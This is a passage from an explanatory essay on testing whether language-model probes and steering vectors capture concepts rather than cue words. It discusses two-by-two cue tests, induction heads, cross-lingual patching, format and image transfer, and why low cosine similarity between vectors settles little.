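The misleading requests hardly lower the probe's score on world effect, but Choo and colleagues label that question by the explicit verb in the request, so "Find a hotel" counts as only looking even if the person plans to book. Because the wording nearly determines the right answer, this result is weak evidence that the probe uses meaning. On transformation, the bag of words does worse than guessing, while the probe stays above 50 percent. Choo and colleagues conclude that the probes capture something beyond the surface cues their baselines use, and they call the misleading requests a targeted stress test, not a full measure of robustness.

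### A two-by-two test for a civic probe

The same design would work for the civic study. A researcher would write four kinds of sentences, with the concept present or absent and the cue words present or absent, and score them all with the same probe. In the invented examples below, the cue words are "civic", "duty" and "community".

| | Cue words present | Cue words absent |
|---|---|---|
| Civic concern present | Dana reported the broken streetlight out of civic duty, because the whole community uses the road. | Dana reported the broken streetlight, though she never goes out at night, because other people use the road. |
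| Civic concern absent | Dana reported the broken streetlight between the civic theatre and the community pool because her brother, the electrician on duty, would be paid to fix it. | Dana reported the broken streetlight between the cinema and the swimming pool because her brother, the electrician on call, would be paid to fix it. |

Dana does the same thing in all four sentences and only her reason changes, so a probe can't succeed by recognising streetlights or complaints to the council. Someone who thinks civic conduct depends on what people do, not why they do it, would label the bottom row differently, so the researcher needs to settle the definition before writing the sentences.

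Write *s*(both), *s*(concept), *s*(cue) and *s*(neither) for the average scores in the four cells. Then

concept effect = ½ × [*s*(both) − *s*(cue) + *s*(concept) − *s*(neither)]

cue effect = ½ × [*s*(both) − *s*(concept) + *s*(cue) − *s*(neither)]

In the invented two-number model from the start, the four scores are 1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0. The concept effect is 0.1 and the cue effect is 0.9. Comparing only *s*(both) with *s*(neither) gives the sum of the two effects, 1, and can't separate them.

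Both mixed cells are necessary. A probe might recognise "civic" in "civic duty" but not in "civic theatre", and never respond to civic concern expressed in other words. It would score 1 when the cue word and the concept are both present and 0 in the other three cells. It would pass a cue-only test even though it depends on the word, and only the cell with the concept and no cue words would reveal that dependence.

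The missing "Pretend you're" opening may shift the scores in all four cells by the same amount. Any such shift cancels out in both effects, so the researcher wouldn't need to know which score is neutral.

One set of four sentences is far too small a test. A useful test would have dozens of sets, with different cue words and situations, and people would check the labels without seeing the scores. It should include a bag-of-words classifier as a baseline. The democracy probe could also score the same sentences, since some of its training passages contain "civic engagement". Some sets should express civic concern in a grumpy or informal tone and private motives in a formal, approving one. Otherwise, a civic vector that detects only the respectable tone of words like "communal" could still rank the top row above the bottom.

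## Comparing a concept's direction across words, formats and languages

Paraphrase and cue-word tests assume that a model represents some concepts separately from the words for them. If it doesn't, even a carefully trained probe can't fully pass both kinds of test. Bau Lab's *Are Concepts Different from Words?*, the opening notes of a course, describes concepts as invariants, or structures that stay the same when a text changes language or phrasing. Researchers can look for them by changing the language, question format or medium and checking which parts of the model keep the same function.

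### Copying a word and copying its meaning

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for such parts among attention heads, the components of each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Earlier work had found heads that copy text one token at a time, and they suspected that other heads copy whole words.

They tested this by patching, which means recording a component's output on one prompt and inserting it while the model processes another. For example, "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". They patched each head's output into a prompt without the earlier copy of the word, at the point where the model was about to write "w", and measured whether "ax" became more likely one step later. A head whose output at that point raises the probability of "ax" probably carries information about the whole word.

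They then switched off each kind of head in Llama 2 7B by replacing its output with an average. Without the concept heads, the model got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but copied text as well as before. Without the token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense strings but could still translate. With 32 token heads off, it paraphrased text it should have copied. For example, a sentence that began "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" became "I have reread my comments on his lines".

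Each kind of damage leaves intact what the other destroys, which is good evidence that the model can handle a word's meaning without its exact tokens. The pattern was similar on Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B but less clear on Pythia 6.9B, an older model. It was also weaker for single-token words, so word length may explain some of the difference.

### One concept in several languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, patched whole hidden states between translation prompts on Llama 2 7B. Suppose the first prompt is to translate "book" from German to Italian, and the second is to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. When they patched early layers, the model still gave the Chinese word for lemon. From about layer 12 it gave "limone", the Italian for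 lemon, and from about layer 16 it gave "libro", the Italian for book. The model therefore settles the output language before the concept.

A model could do this without a shared concept of a book, if it had a separate version for each language and a way to translate between each pair. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the hidden states for one concept over prompts in five input languages and inserted the average. If each hidden state is a concept part *c* plus a language part *l*, the average is

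*c* + (*l*₁ + *l*₂ + *l*₃ + *l*₄ + *l*₅)/5

and the concept part survives intact. They expected separate versions to interfere with one another. Instead, the correct Chinese word became more likely than with a single language, and the same happened on six other models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

But separate versions of the concept might not interfere with each other. If the later layers were linear, the output for an average would be the average of the five outputs, and all five favour the same Chinese word. Averaging would then cancel errors even if the five versions had nothing in common. Real layers aren't linear, so the result is still evidence for a shared concept, but weaker evidence than Dumas and colleagues suggest.

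Feucht and colleagues report that different heads carry the concept and the translation task. When they patched 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, the model wrote the Chinese word for "child". Patching the heads that carry the task changed the output language but kept the concept.

Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only very simple concepts. "Book" has close equivalents in most languages, but a French translator must choose between "civique" and "citoyen" for "civic". In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found that abstract words also behave less uniformly within English. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral template, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five others, including one about the feelings a word evokes. They measured how each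 word's hidden state moved between templates.

No single direction explained more than 15 percent of the variation in these movements. The movements of more concrete words tended to be closer to the average direction. In four models, the rank correlation between a word's concreteness and its distance from that average was between −0.21 and −0.41. These modest correlations suggest that a vector for "justice" from one template is a somewhat worse guide to "justice" in other contexts than a vector for "bread" is to "bread".

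### Word overlap at different layers

A hidden state that represents a shared concept also holds a great deal of information about the wording. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* compares the influence of meaning and wording using sets of three sentences, each consisting of an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that keeps most of the original's words but changes its meaning. A layer passes if its hidden states for the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the one for the distractor. The sentences come from CounterFact, where the distractors mostly change a name, and SugarCrepe++, where they change an object, an attribute or a relation in a description.

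Word overlap caused errors at every depth in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, though later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably. Models trained specifically to place sentences of similar meaning close together were almost perfect on CounterFact, but they still struggled on SugarCrepe++ when the distractor changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

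A layer can fail this test and still support a good probe. In the invented model with one number for the concept and one for each of two synonyms, the original sentence could be at (1, 3, 0), the paraphrase at (1, 0, 3) and the distractor at (0, 3, 0). The original has a cosine of 0.1 with its paraphrase and 0.95 with the distractor, so the layer fails badly, but a probe that reads only the first number classifies all three sentences correctly. The test is most relevant to methods that compare whole hidden states. A trained probe can ignore most of the vocabulary if doing so helps it fit its training data.

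Linear probes for the current token performed very well in the early layers, worst around the middle of the network, and somewhat better after that, before declining again near the end. Performance on several standard tests of sentence meaning, including classification and retrieval, also dipped at roughly 40 to 60 percent of the network's depth. The best layers for meaning were usually among the last few, but not always the very last. These results don't support a smooth progression from representing words in early layers to representing meaning in late ones.

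A researcher therefore can't find the best layer for a concept by looking for where the words are hardest to recover. The civic study read hidden states about two-thirds of the way through each network. That is just past this dip, if the dip falls in the same place in the study's older models. The study also used only the last token, and on CounterFact the last token did consistently worse than an average over all tokens.

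A better test would score the three kinds of sentence with the actual probe at several layers. At a good layer, the score would change little for the paraphrase and a lot for the distractor. Henry found that a concept's direction changes with depth, so each layer needs its own probe. The researcher should choose the layer using one set of sentences and report results on another.

### The same relation in a new format

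In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) asked whether a concept keeps its direction when the format of the question changes. They used seven relations between words, including antonymy, synonymy, and cause and effect. Their prompts gave only examples, such as "hot → cold", and never named the relation, so the vectors can't depend on a concept word like "opposite". Each relation appeared in three formats: a list of English examples, a list in French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice questions.

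They built two kinds of vector from the attention heads of four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models:

- A function vector comes from heads that affect the answer. The researchers scramble the examples in a prompt ("house → cold"), restore one head's average output from intact prompts, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises. They rank heads by this rise and add up the outputs of the top few.
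- A concept vector comes from heads that treat prompts with the same relation alike. For each head, they calculate the cosine between its outputs on every pair of 1,050 prompts. They then measure how well these cosines match a table with 1 for pairs that share a relation and 0 for the rest, and add up the outputs of the best-matching heads.

The two methods' top-20 lists shared at most four heads in any model. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, while concept vectors grouped prompts mainly by relation.

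The second result partly follows from the method, because Opiełka and colleagues chose the concept heads for their consistency across these same formats. Their steering experiment is a better test. They gave the model a prompt with three antonym examples, two English-to-French translations and then a new word, and tried to steer it towards that word's antonym. The table shows one case on Llama 3.1 70B, where the word was "salty". Without steering, the model gave a probability of 49 percent to the start of the French translation and 2 percent to "sweet".

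| Source of the antonym vector | Largest gains with the function vector (points) | Largest gain with the concept vector (points) |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", 56 | "sweet", 49 |
| French examples | "su", 31, and "dou", 27 | "sweet", 54 |
| English multiple choice | an opening bracket, 53 | "sweet", 35 |

"Su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The multiple-choice vector mainly made the model start its answer with a label like "(a)".

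Across the relations, function vectors had the strongest effects when the formats matched and often lost them when the formats differed. Concept vectors had weaker but more consistent effects. They did very little when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they may strengthen a relation the model has already detected without being able to introduce one. The pull towards French was negligible in the two smaller models.

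A researcher who tried several vectors in one format and kept the one with the strongest effect would therefore tend to keep one that mixes the concept with the format. The same risk applies to vectors used to read a concept. The civic study also changed format between building its vectors and scoring its test texts. Rebuilding the vectors from a different template, or from French prompts, would show whether the 35 dilemmas keep their scores.

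### From text to images

Switching between text and images removes more of the wording than switching between languages does. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied three models that generate text and images with the same weights. For each of eight contrasts, they built one vector from 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and another from 100 pairs of images that differed in the same way. They added each vector to the model's hidden states while it generated the other medium, and used a language model to judge whether the output had shifted in the intended direction.

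Recovery is the transferred vector's success divided by that of the medium's own vector. For emotion, average recovery was 0.95 both from text to images and from images to text. For size, it was 1.12 from text to images but only 0.32 in the other direction, and left against right hardly transferred either way (0.08 and 0.01). Values above 1 can be misleading because two of the models had weak image vectors, which makes any transferred vector look good by comparison.

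The transfer from images to text is more relevant to concerns about word choice, because the image vector comes from pictures without any emotion word, whereas the sentence vector comes from the hidden state at the word "happy" or "sad". If adding the image vector makes a story happier, the vector can't just represent the word "happy". The result was most consistent in UniAR, a model whose image tokens come from an encoder already aligned with language, so its training may have built in some of the sharing between images and text.

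A vector that transfers can still carry a word's associations. Zeng and colleagues built a vector from English sentences and their French translations, which differ only in language. When they added it during image generation, the pictures filled with mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters, and the people looked more feminine. Similarly, a vector built from "civic" might produce pictures of town halls. Such pictures would show that the vector's effect goes beyond the word's spelling, but not that the vector represents civic responsibility.

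### Why a low cosine settles little

Two words' vectors can contain the same concept and still have a low cosine. In the three-number example, the two synonyms' vectors both contain the whole concept, but their cosine is only 0.1. Something similar happens in real models, where Opiełka and colleagues' French function vector still produced an antonym, but in French. A high cosine is ambiguous too, because it can come from a shared reference word.

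Zeng and colleagues found only a moderate rank correlation (0.38) between the cosine similarity of a concept's text and image vectors and how well the vectors transferred. In Emu3.5, one of the three models, the cosines were close to zero for every concept except colour. Its text vectors still steered images slightly better than its image vectors did, though the image vectors were weak.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason why very different directions can have the same effect. For a small change to a hidden state, the change in the model's output scores is roughly linear. If *v* is the steering vector, α its strength and *J* the matrix that converts changes in the hidden state into changes in the output, then

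change in output ≈ α*Jv*

Suppose some direction *n* has no effect on the output, so that *Jn* = 0. Then *J*(*v* + *n*) = *Jv*, so *v* and *v* + *n* steer the model identically. Since *n* can be arbitrarily long, the cosine between *v* and *v* + *n* can be close to zero. We therefore can't tell from behaviour alone which of these vectors is "the" direction for a concept.

To test this, they built two vectors for each of five traits, including formality and truthfulness, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. One was the mean difference over 50 pairs of prompts and the other was the first principal component. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Yet when automatic classifiers rated the steered text for the trait, the ratings differed little between the two vectors in every case, with Cohen's *d* of at most about 0.25.

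The most striking pair, with a cosine of −0.54 for sentiment on Llama, deserves some suspicion. The two vectors could have the same effective part, but if they are equally long, that part can make up at most 23 percent of their squared length, and the remainders must have a cosine of −0.54 or lower. A simpler explanation is that the second vector may have the wrong sign, because principal component analysis doesn't determine which end of a line is positive. In that case it should have pushed sentiment in the opposite direction, and the small difference between the two steered outputs would suggest that neither vector did much. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that their vectors reliably shift behaviour, but this comparison reports only the difference between the steered outputs, not how far either is from unsteered text.

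Other results also suggest that the equivalence is less exact than the mathematics implies. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector of the same length to the truthfulness vector on Qwen, the next-token scores moved by 118 units, more than the 113 units that steering itself had moved them. The perpendicular vector therefore affected the output, even though it barely changed the classifiers' scores. In a test with several kinds of prompt, *d* reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifier scores, but *d* is already divided by the spread of the scores, so extra noise should normally make it smaller.

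The experiment compared two methods on the same prompts rather than two words for one concept, so it doesn't show that "communal" and "embedded" would steer a model alike. But it makes a low cosine between their directions poor evidence that they would steer it differently.

### What steering adds to a probe score

A probe score doesn't show whether the model uses the information. If adding the probe's direction changes the output in the expected way, and adding a random vector of the same length doesn't, something in that direction affects what the model does. If the effect also appears in French, in multiple-choice questions or with images, it is much less likely to be explained by English spelling or a single template.

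But even a successful steering experiment doesn't show that the probe's scores are valid. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the later layers use only the first. Adding (1, 3) or (1, −3) then steers the model identically, because both vectors add 1 to the first number. But a probe's score is a dot product that includes the second number too, so a text with hidden state (0, 2) scores 6 with one vector and −6 with the other.

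Steering may also change the model's activations in ways that ordinary text never does. Steering strongly enough towards "civic" could make the model write about voting and volunteering even if its answers don't normally depend on that direction.

Ceresa and Ceresa's synonym check could include both kinds of evidence. A researcher would build vectors for "communal", "embedded" and an unrelated adjective such as "musical", each against "independent", and add each one at the same strength while the model answers the 35 dilemmas in English and in French. People would then rate how communal these answers and the unsteered answers are, without knowing which vector, if any, was used. If "communal" and "embedded" both raised the ratings well above "musical" in both languages, the shared effect would probably come from their meaning. The researcher would still have to check whether the same unsteered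 texts score high on both vectors.
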